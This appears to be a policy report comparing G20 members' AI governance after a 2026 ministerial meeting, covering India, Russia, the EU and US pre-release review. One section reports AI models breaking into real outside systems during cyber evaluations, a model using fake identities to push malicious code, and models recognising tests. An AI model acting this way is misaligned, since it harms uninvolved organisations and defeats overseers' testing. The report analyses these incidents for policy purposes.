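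The summit did not settle the chip dispute. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, saw more personal diplomacy than public breakthroughs. The two sides extended their trade truce, due to expire in November, by two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists technology restrictions among the questions that the two sides appeared to have postponed to the next round.

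The G20 summit in Miami may give Trump and Xi another chance to discuss them. Delegates helping to draft the leaders' declaration complained as early as July that the Americans were treating the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two men, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

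## India, Russia and members that explained their endorsement less

Indian and Russian officials spoke well of the Chapel Hill meeting, but neither government explained what it thought of the advice on regulation. India's other statements show that it agrees with Washington about new AI laws but disagrees about who should build the most capable models. Russian officials talked mainly about what they had got into the texts. The laws that Japan, Britain, South Korea, Brazil and Canada have passed or dropped are better evidence of their views than the little their ministers said.

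### India's meetings in Chapel Hill

Jitin Prasada led the Indian delegation. He is a minister of state, a rank below the cabinet, for both commerce and information technology, so his portfolio covered both strands of the meeting. India's IT ministry described his trip in a release of 7 September, which the Indian telecoms news site TelecomTalk retold at length. The ministry's summary of the Carolina Principles closely matched the US Commerce Department's but left out the preference for existing rules.

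The ministry gave more space to Prasada's talks with other delegates, which help show who attended. France sent Anne Le Henanff, its minister delegate for AI, and Germany sent two parliamentary state secretaries, who rank below a minister. Prasada also met Gaspard Banyankimbona, the African Union's commissioner for science and technology, so the African Union very probably took part. South Africa is the only member known to have been absent.

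Prasada offered African countries "India Stack", a set of public digital systems for identity, payments and document sharing. Like the United States, India was promoting its own technology stack, but for public services rather than advanced AI.

He also talked to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, about developing benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) for India. A model that does well on tests in English may still give poor answers in Tamil or misunderstand an Indian legal term, and a buyer in India has few ways of finding out beforehand. Benchmarks could also test whether a model's safeguards work in Indian languages, but the ministry did not mention that use.

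### The "mechanism for safeguards for AI"

In his meeting with Lutnick, Prasada "proposed strengthening AI technology partnership and shared mechanism for safeguards for AI", according to TelecomTalk's account of the release. "Shared" could be an adjective, meaning that Prasada proposed a mechanism that India and the United States would run together, or a verb, meaning that he told Lutnick about a mechanism that India already had or was planning.

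A joint mechanism would be the bigger step, because the two governments might test models together or warn each other about dangerous failures, neither of which appears in the Carolina Principles. Washington may have been open to the idea, since it discussed an AI incident notification system with China later that month. Prasada may instead have been describing India's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 and which works through Indian universities and research centres.

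The American accounts do not show whether Prasada proposed a joint mechanism, and Washington gave no public answer to any such proposal. In its post about the meeting, the Commerce Department mentioned only 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Lutnick told reporters that the two countries were building an AI stack together, and IANS reports nothing from him about safeguards.

The proposal could also come from an idea of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's, though no official has connected the two. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, he asked the G20 for a "global compact" on AI, according to the Maldivian news site The Press. He wanted it to include human oversight, transparency, "safety-by-design" (building precautions into a system from the start), and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. A mechanism with one partner would be a modest start on such a compact.

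Modi's compact goes well beyond the text that Prasada endorsed ten months later. Safety-by-design is a rule set in advance, and a compact with common prohibitions would bring national policies closer together, which Kratsios said the Principles did not require. India could endorse the Principles without giving up the idea, because the preamble allows for international discussions, but it did not get any of the compact into the G20's texts.

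### Few new laws, but some new bodies

India set out its domestic approach in the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, called "Do No Harm" the core principle and emphasised sandboxes and a flexible system, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office. The top civil servant in the IT ministry, S. Krishnan, said the framework would focus on "human-centric development" and on reducing potential harms. This focus on potential harms differs from the advice of Jensen Huang, who told ministers to regulate only actual harm.

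India's position on legislation is close to that of the United States. The Guidelines conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the risks. Points III.1 and III.3 of the Carolina Principles give nearly the same advice. The government took this approach when it wanted platforms to label AI-generated content. It amended rules under an IT law from 2000 rather than asking parliament for a new statute, and the amended rules took effect in February 2026.

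India's labelling rule also shows the limits of the agreement. It binds platforms before anyone has been deceived, and the EU's duty to label deepfakes also applies in advance. India and the EU reached similar rules by different legal routes, so people who argue about whether a country has "an AI law" can overlook how much it demands of companies.

India and the United States disagree more clearly about institutions. India's Guidelines recommend a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a committee of experts to advise it, and a role for the AI Safety Institute in testing and research. Stan reported that the United States had planned to press members not to set up new oversight bodies, but the agreed texts do not include that request. Indian officials could also say that their group only coordinates existing regulators and does not license anything.

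India and the United States also differ on copyright. Lutnick asked ministers to embrace fair use and fair dealing. In December 2025, a committee at India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting AI developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, without asking the owner, as long as they paid royalties. Officials from that department travelled with Prasada. The proposal matches neither of the two approaches that ministers named in the Statement, because owners could not refuse but would be paid. It does fit the ministers' remark about "fair and appropriate remuneration", so India could endorse the passage as easily as the Americans could.

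India probably has different reasons from the United States for avoiding a large AI law. It has many software companies and start-ups, and it wants to use AI in public services for 1.4 billion people, where cost matters a lot. Indian officials want light rules at home partly to help Indian companies compete with American products, whereas American officials want light rules abroad partly to help sell those products.

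### Who should build the models

At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar gave the clearest Indian statement on dependence. He said countries should be free to create their own AI models in line with their national priorities, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He also said AI could be "a transformational driver" of prosperity, but warned that its misuse was sharpening bias and eroding mutual respect.

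Few governments would disagree with this claim if it is taken literally. No G20 member claims that India may not train a model, and the Carolina Principles leave each country to set its own policies. But the legal freedom to train an advanced model is of little use to a country that cannot buy the very large number of chips required. Training one also takes a great deal of electricity, as well as engineers whom American companies want to hire too.

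Lutnick described a different division of work. "The idea is the frontier models are clearly American models," he told reporters in Chapel Hill, using "frontier" for the most capable models. Other countries could develop national champions in other parts of the stack and connect them to American models, IANS reports. He also said each country could decide whether to deploy frontier or open-weight models. He saw "an extraordinary opportunity" for India in building the stack together.

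India would gain from this arrangement because its companies could sell applications, run data centres and design chips without spending billions of dollars to catch up with the leading American developers. But the most valuable part would stay in the United States, which could cut off access to it. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, made the objection more bluntly than Jaishankar in the same UN debate, saying that developing countries must become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets". Malaysia is not a G20 member, but his complaint applies to Lutnick's proposal.

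Modi had given the economic side of the argument in Johannesburg. He said that technology's opportunities and resources were becoming concentrated "in a few hands" and that this was an obstacle to innovation, according to the Embassy of India in Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025). His argument gained a concrete example seven months later, when Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

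The government's main answer is the India AI Mission. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20* describes how the programme gives universities, start-ups and small companies access to powerful computers so that they can develop models they could not otherwise afford. In 2025 the government also chose a Bengaluru start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a large language model for Indian languages. Most of the chips in the programme come from American companies. People who use an Indian model trained on them do not depend on an American developer, but India still needs American chips to train the next model, and US export controls can restrict their sale.

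A government with limited money that builds a national model may end up with one several years behind the best, and hospitals and companies that have to use it lose the benefits of a better one. Ministers described this opportunity cost in III.6. Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper, and Modi seems to favour this, since he asked in Johannesburg for technology that follows "open-source" rather than "exclusive" models. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is a concern for India because it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps on security grounds in 2020.

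In the same speech Modi said that technology applications should be "global" rather than merely "national". This can fit with Jaishankar's position, although it sounds like the opposite, because Modi was talking about sharing technology widely and Jaishankar about who controls it once a country has it. For example, an open-weight model that an Indian company adapts and runs on its own computers would satisfy both.

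India's agreement on 6G suggests that it does not object to foreign technology as such. During the Chapel Hill meeting, it joined the United States and 24 other countries in an effort to ensure that new networks reflect "our shared security interests", the US Commerce Department announced. India had already left the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021. As a member of the group, it can help shape standards and buy from several suppliers.

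AI offers less choice because only a few companies make the most capable models. That may be why India is trying to build its own models while cooperating so readily on networks. It is also seeking American help to become less dependent. TelecomTalk reports that Prasada encouraged Lutnick to support more US investment in the second phase of India's semiconductor programme. If the programme succeeds, India would make more of its own chips, though probably not the most advanced ones for many years.

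### What Russian officials said about the texts

Russia did comment briefly on the result. On 4 September its digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told the news agency TASS that the work in Chapel Hill could "unambiguously" be considered successful, according to *Шадаев назвал успешной встречу G20 по инновациям в США* (Shafirko, 2026), a report for the state news site Vesti. Shadaev called the meeting the first of that year's specialised ministers' meetings to end with consensus documents. The report does not mention whether he attended, but he may have led the Russian delegation. The Chinese commerce ministry did not name that delegation's head when it listed Jiang's meetings.

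Shadaev said that the texts contained several Russian principles. The table compares the three he named with the agreed wording.

| Shadaev's point | Closest wording in the G20 texts | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for national sovereignty | Members should "preserve national sovereignty" | The United States, which had promised to respect "sovereign policy frameworks" before the talks |
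| A risk-oriented approach to using innovations | "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" | The EU, whose AI Act sorts systems by risk |
| Overcoming barriers to international technology transfer | Access to "secure and trustworthy AI models" | China, which asked for open and non-discriminatory standards |

Shadaev was right that sovereignty and risk appear in the texts, but Russia was not the only member that wanted them there, and no public draft shows who proposed the words. His claim about technology transfer is weaker, because the G20 ministers mentioned it in the Statement to object to governments that force companies to hand over technology. Shadaev was probably thinking of the Western sanctions and export controls that keep advanced chips out of Russia, which the Statement doesn't oblige any country to lift.

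In the published remarks, he did not discuss the preference for existing rules or mention the Carolina Principles by name. Neither the remarks nor the endorsement shows whether Russia agrees with Washington about regulation.

After the G20 finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, finance minister Anton Siluanov said that G20 countries had agreed to exchange information on how they use AI in different fields, according to *Антон Силуанов сообщил о договорённостях стран G20 обмениваться данными по ИИ*, from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. He expected this to speed up world growth, and said that AI could take over routine work for the state and improve its decisions. Like Shadaev, he presented the G20 as a way to spread the technology and did not talk about its dangers.

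### The Russian sherpa's remarks in October

Denis Agafonov, Russia's sherpa since May 2026 and head of the president's expert directorate, spoke to Russian reporters in Washington on 2 October, at the end of a two-day sherpa meeting. He called the American draft for the leaders' summit "fairly concise" but substantive, and said that adopting it would be a good sign for the G20, according to *G20 Could Become Platform for Discussing AI Regulation* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International.

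He spoke mostly warmly of the American hosts. *США обеспечили учет предложений России по проектам итоговых документов G20* (2026), a report by the state agency RIA Novosti, quotes him as saying that they had approached the presidency "responsibly" and had taken adequate account of Russian proposals for the draft documents. But he regretted that they had cut some formats for business leaders, and he called South Africa's exclusion "absolutely unlawful", Sputnik International reports. He did not identify the proposals, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI.

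Agafonov also said that the specialised groups' agreements so far "broadly reflect our main priorities and approaches" (Belkin, 2026, *Шерпа: договоренности на встречах G20 в США в целом отражают подходы РФ*). That would include the texts from Chapel Hill, but his example was energy, where Russia was pleased that no source of power received priority. He added that it would be better to judge the results on 16 December, after the summit.

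Agafonov's only reported remark on AI came when a reporter asked whether the G20 could become the place where countries reach an agreement on it. He replied that the G20 would "probably be a suitable platform for discussion", since it brings together different views. Sputnik International's headline was about discussing AI regulation, but he mentioned neither regulation nor a Russian plan for it.

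In July he had described the G20 as an effective mechanism for working out universal rules for a world economy whose centres of growth are shifting, according to Govorit Moskva's *Шерпа России в G20 заявил о важности отстаивания интересов страны в объединении*. If Russia applied the same idea to AI, it would want more from the G20 than the Carolina Principles offer. By early December, the open disputes Russian diplomats mentioned were about trade, RIA Novosti reported in *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

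### Russian policy on AI sovereignty

Russia's national AI strategy explains Shadaev's choice of words better than the officials' remarks do. In Chapel Hill, he was largely claiming that the G20 had accepted phrases from that strategy. President Putin approved it in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The revised text names technological sovereignty as a principle and defines it as the necessary level of independence in AI, partly through a preference for Russian technology. It also calls for regulation to match the level of risk.

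Putin put the point more strongly at a Moscow AI conference in November 2025, saying that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI systems. He presented this as a matter of values as well as technology, because language models influence what people read and believe. Russia and India both want national models. India can buy American chips but fears losing access to American models, while sanctions have already cut Russia off from much of this technology, so Russia's pursuit of sovereignty is partly a plan for managing without it.

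Russia has publicly supported a central role for the United Nations in international AI governance. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, called for global AI governance with the UN at its core and in line with each country's laws. Brazil, India, China and Indonesia supported the same text, so at least five members that endorsed the Carolina Principles in 2026 had called for a central UN role the year before. The principles do not contradict the Rio text, but they do nothing to give the UN that role.

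### Japan and Britain

Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, told a press conference after the meeting that his country would "work toward social implementation to realize growth and prosperity using AI", Jiji Press reported. "Social implementation" is a common Japanese policy term for putting a technology into everyday use, an emphasis that fits the Carolina Principles well.

Japan also has a general AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025. It mainly promotes research and use, and it sets no fines for companies that fail to cooperate with the government, so American officials who warn against general AI laws would find little in it to object to. A country with a general AI law can therefore regulate AI more lightly than one that relies on strict sector rules.

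Britain published the Ministerial Statement without adding any comment, as its listing of the G20 document shows. Its domestic approach dates from a 2023 white paper, in which the government asked existing regulators to apply common principles to AI in their own fields. This approach is closer to III.1 than most other members' policies are. But Britain also has an AI Security Institute that examines advanced models, some before release, with the companies' agreement. British ministers could therefore endorse the Principles without changing British policy and still want the pre-release tests that the text omits.

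### South Korea, Brazil and Canada

South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Like the EU, South Korea already had a general AI law in force when it endorsed III.2, though the Korean law is less strict and its penalties are much smaller.

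Brazil has moved in the same direction. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, and sent it to the lower house. Brazil's delegation met Jiang in Chapel Hill, but Yicai does not report what the delegates said.

Canada's proposed general law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended before members could vote on it. That left Canada relying on existing law, as the Principles recommend. Its government had wanted more, however, and was still calling for "public trust and safety" before the Chapel Hill meeting.

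Canada has also looked for technology partners besides the United States. In November 2025 it formed a technology and innovation partnership with Australia and India, which Modi announced on the sidelines of the Johannesburg summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

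## Whether advanced AI needs oversight before harm occurs

G20 members disagree on two questions about AI regulation. The first is whether companies should have duties to meet before anyone is hurt, or whether courts and penalties should deal with damage afterwards. The second is whether a government should write rules for AI in general or let the regulator of each field apply its own. A government can answer each question independently, but people often confuse the two because the EU AI Act covers AI in general and imposes duties before harm occurs, and American officials dislike both features.

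| | Rules in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | The EU AI Act makes developers of the most advanced models assess large-scale risks, whatever people use the models for | The US Justice Department prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers, in any industry |
| **Sector-specific** | The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI diagnostic tools before hospitals can buy them | Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from a student lender in 2025 over claims that its AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants |

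The Justice Department example comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In it, he told the attorney general to prioritize such cases under existing criminal law.

Both sides already use both preventive rules and liability. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. The dispute is therefore over a fairly narrow question, whether companies that make the most capable general-purpose models should have legal duties before harm occurs. Kratsios's argument in Chapel Hill was mostly about the scope of regulation, while Huang's advice to regulate only actual harm was about its timing. A government could agree with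 Kratsios about sector regulators and still want to test models before release.

### The case for acting early

Liability is supposed to make carelessness more expensive than care, but it does this badly when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to pay $10 million a year for a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times that much expected harm.

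The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1984 about dangerous activities in general. He said liability also fails when victims cannot tell who harmed them or nobody sues.

Some harms happen too fast or are too permanent for a court to help much. A judge can order compensation for an attack on a hospital's network but can't undo the harm to patients who missed treatment. No one can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

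A general-purpose model also has no sector regulator while its developer is training it, and TechRepublic called existing agencies "ill-equipped for autonomous systems."

People who would rather wait reply that the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess. They argue that no AI accident has caused $100 billion in damage, and that a government that regulates against every imaginable catastrophe can always justify more regulation. They can add that the leading developers are worth far more than $1 billion and would lose customers as well as lawsuits, so their incentives to prevent harm are stronger than the example suggests. This is a fair point about the largest companies, but it doesn't address smaller developers or harms that nobody traces to their source.

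### The case for waiting

Regulators cannot target a risk they do not understand, and the EU's own experience supports this. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to add rules for these models, which soon became the main subject of the debate. A government that had quickly passed the 2021 draft would have had a general AI law that largely missed the most powerful AI.

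The reply is that a rule can be useful without naming the danger. It can require a company to test its model, keep records and report what goes wrong, and the regulator can write narrower rules once it has seen the results. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own tests, saying it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). This reply answers the objection only if the regulator has people who can interpret the results, and the EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models is small.

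Early rules can also favour established companies, which can afford compliance more easily than start-ups and are more likely to be consulted when officials write the rules. The American scheme for reviewing models before release is an example, although it is voluntary. Companies cannot plan a release around criteria they do not know, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely been left out when the White House previewed the scheme to industry.

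Stan's evidence is a stronger argument against secrecy than against setting rules in advance, and a government can fix secrecy by publishing. It can also spare small developers the heaviest duties. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The drawback of such a threshold is that a small company with a dangerous model has lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one.

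### What the 2026 incidents established

The Star reported that Virkkunen spoke in Chapel Hill of a "recent spate of attacks by rogue AI models", but did not specify which attacks she meant. She was almost certainly referring to some or all of the three sets of incidents that were public by then.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during an evaluation. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation.

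The news prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations; the earliest case was in April. Chan reports that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed. Anthropic wrote that it stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, and notified the organisations four days later.

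In early August the UK AI Security Institute reported deceptive and harmful behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models during its own testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026). CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes one case in which a model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The institute later wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted.

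The words "attack" and "rogue" can be misleading here. No person at these companies seems to have intended an attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Anthropic's models were doing a hacking exercise with a fictional target, but they pursued it on real systems. They had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds for customers. The incidents therefore show what models can do when developers remove some safeguards, and are weaker evidence about the products the public uses.

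The most important fact for the argument about timing is that two organisations did not know anyone had broken in, so they could not have sued. Hugging Face knew, but for five days it could not have named a defendant. Criminal law would not have helped much either, because the main American statute on computer intrusion generally requires intentional access. A civil claim for negligence remains possible, but the developer holds the evidence the victim needs. OpenAI could largely choose how many details to share, and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said it should share "far more details".

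However, the incidents do not support every kind of early rule. They happened during testing, so a government review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. In the British case, a government body was running the test. A duty to keep test systems properly closed off and to report escapes might have helped. Virkkunen told an interviewer on 9 October that the EU is "well equipped" because the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of a model, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But the Act's duties on systemic risk already applied to new models, and the incidents happened anyway. A defender of the Act can answer that the Commission could not yet enforce those duties when the break-ins occurred.

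In the British follow-up, the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replay of the scenario but more often said they were being tested. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tests, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in use.

### Do American courts and states reach the same result?

Virkkunen claims that the United States reaches similar protections by another route. According to Stan, she bases this on court cases and on state law, where she counted hundreds of rules. The easiest way to test her claim is to compare American measures with their European counterparts.

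| Measure | Who must comply | What becomes public | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Nobody; developers choose to take part | The executive order, but not the detailed framework or the benchmarks | The order sets no penalty |
| Planned EU framework for pre-release testing | Not announced | No text yet | Not announced |
| White House accord and auditor deadline | Six companies that signed | The general commitments | No legal penalty |
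| EU AI Act duties for the most advanced models | Any company offering such a model in the EU | A summary of training data; most safety documents go to the Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; in extreme cases a recall |
| California's law on advanced models | Large developers | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
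| Meta's settlement with US states | Meta | The terms | States can go back to court |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Audit reports and an archive of advertisements | Fines of up to 6 percent of turnover |

Virkkunen's best example is Meta's August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement costs Meta $12.19 billion over ten years. Stan notes that under European law, platforms are expected to work towards such protections on their own, so the results are similar.

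But dozens of states had sued Meta over harm to young users in October 2023, and the terms bind no other company. The case also involved a familiar product, millions of users and a company that everyone could identify. The victims of the 2026 break-ins had none of these advantages. Courts can reach much the same result as European regulators when harm is widespread and visible, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle an accident that happens once.

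California's law imposes requirements before harm occurs. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to the state. In one respect the law is more open than the EU AI Act, under which most of this material goes to the Commission in confidence. California and the EU do converge here, but through legislation rather than court rulings. California's penalties are weaker than the EU's, and its definition of an incident is narrower. Loss of control over a model is reportable mainly when someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under California's law.

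State law is also an uncertain basis for Virkkunen's claim because federal officials want to limit it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws. If the administration succeeds, some of the safeguards she counted will no longer apply.

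### Pre-release review in Washington and Brussels

The United States is ahead of the EU on government access to unreleased models. Trump's June order sets out a three-step review. First, a developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". Finally, the government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can repair weaknesses before the public gets the model. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release.

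The order was a change for the Trump administration, which had promised to leave developers alone. According to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), it was prompted by concern about Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to expose weaknesses in computer systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating advanced models before release. That engagement seems to have begun slightly earlier, since the Commerce Department had already signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

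The order rules out a mandatory licence, but companies may feel less free than it suggests. Sam Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model through a voluntary process, adding, "But we of course did it." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates". That same month, the Commerce Department had blocked two Anthropic models over a reported way around their safeguards, forcing the company to take both offline for everyone for more than two weeks. The government acted before any known harm, and more harshly than the EU had acted against any AI developer under the AI Act.

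One clear weakness of the American review is that its official tests cover hacking, while the EU's list of systemic risks also includes chemical and biological incidents and loss of control. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, relying on press leaks, said the framework seemed to miss many core concerns about AI safety.

The White House has also kept its framework for testing AI models secret. It finished the framework in August and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. A coalition of groups argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs to see the framework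 while it considers its own rules. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests classified, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason does not obviously apply to who takes part or how long each step lasts.

The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had shared information about models' capabilities with the public. But a directive in June curbed its role, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

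The EU's plans are less developed. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was working on a "blueprint" for pre-release testing and for giving trusted partners early access, both of which are also in the American order. In October she said that regulators, with help from a group of 60 outside specialists, were advising companies on how to validate their models and how much time to allow. The AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models, but not to submit them to the Commission for approval before release. It is unknown whether the blueprint will add such a step. It is also unclear whether the United States would accept European governments as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment when Axios asked.

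### The September accord and the auditors

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

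The accord became more concrete on 3 December. The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which will determine what the auditors should check, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

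The nearest European equivalent is the code of practice for general-purpose models, whose signatories promise to assess systemic risks and, in many cases, to let independent evaluators test their models. Like the accord, the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still obey the AI Act. No comparable federal law applies to companies that leave the accord, although a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. An audit, unlike an evaluation, normally checks whether a company follows its procedures, and a company can follow them and still release a dangerous model.

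The gap between G20 members may shrink. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, the United States would have general rules for the most advanced AI that apply before harm occurs, about three months after it asked the G20 to rely on existing rules.

### Differences of method and of substance

Virkkunen is right about more than her American hosts want to admit. Lawsuits and European regulation address visible harm to consumers by different methods, with similar results. The two sides also increasingly agree that someone outside the company should examine an advanced model before its public release. The choice of examiner, whether the NSA, a Commerce Department unit or the Commission's AI Office, is also mostly a matter of method.

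The main substantive difference between the EU and the United States is whether a company may refuse oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that skips its risk assessment breaks the law even if no harm follows. In the United States, a developer that skips the federal review or drops its auditor breaks no federal AI rule, and the government would need export controls or another existing power to stop it. The two also disagree about which dangers justify action before harm occurs. The American review focuses on national security and hacking, while the EU's duties cover a wider range of risks. Scope, which the Carolina Principles address in the most detail, matters less to this disagreement than it seemed to in Chapel Hill, because both governments now treat the most capable models as a separate category.

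A serious accident with a released model would probably do the most to change American officials' minds, especially if its developer had declined the voluntary review or the victims had no workable claim in court. An auditor's finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules without consequence would be weaker evidence.

European officials would have reason to reconsider if, without being legally required to, the six companies kept their promises, published the auditors' findings and had fewer escapes from testing. They would also have reason to reconsider if evidence showed that EU users wait months longer for useful models without being any safer.

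Comparing accident rates in the United States and the European Union will not settle whether advanced AI needs oversight before harm occurs, because the same few companies sell largely the same models in both markets. A safeguard that OpenAI adds to satisfy EU regulators may also protect Americans. Records of what outside testers found before release, and whether the developer then fixed it, would be more useful, but most are confidential in both markets for now.

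## Whether a non-binding endorsement changes what governments do

The Carolina Principles are non-binding, so they can change policy only if governments choose to act on them. Governments often follow such texts, especially when someone checks whether they have. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, cannot make law, yet most large economies have written its capital standards into their banking rules. Its members review one another's rules and publish the results. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, issues recommendations and puts countries with serious gaps in their controls on a public "grey list". Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier.

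The G20 ministers' text contains no reporting duty, review date or monitoring body, and in III.9 ministers describe further cooperation as voluntary. Any effect therefore has to come from people who find the text useful for their own purposes.

### Four ways the text could matter

An American trade negotiator could remind the EU that it endorsed III.2 and ask why two sets of rules cover credit scoring. The EU would not lose a legal case over this, but it would have to explain why it has both. The Principles also offer one standard for deciding which digital trade barriers are "unjustified", the word used in the 2025 US-EU trade statement. If two governments copied a point from the Principles into a trade agreement, it would become binding between them.

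The Principles are not binding, but technical standards that follow them could have legal weight. In III.4, ministers aim to promote standards, including international ones, that specify a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. A World Trade Organization agreement generally requires members to base their technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards where these exist. If a standards body adopted AI standards of the kind III.4 describes, a country with stricter rules for, say, AI in medical devices might have to justify the difference.

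The text could also serve as a template, because officials drafting a declaration often start from wording that everyone has already accepted. The OECD's AI recommendation is not binding either, but the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which determines which products the law covers, closely follows the OECD's. Both definitions describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

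A phrase can also stay in use without changing policy much. Japan promoted "data free flow with trust" during its 2019 presidency, and India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the accompanying declaration on the digital economy. Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), which covers the next presidencies of those three countries and Brazil, lists the phrase among its acronyms. Ministers used it again in Chapel Hill. But members still disagree about when data should cross borders, so the phrase's continued use shows only that they were willing to repeat it.

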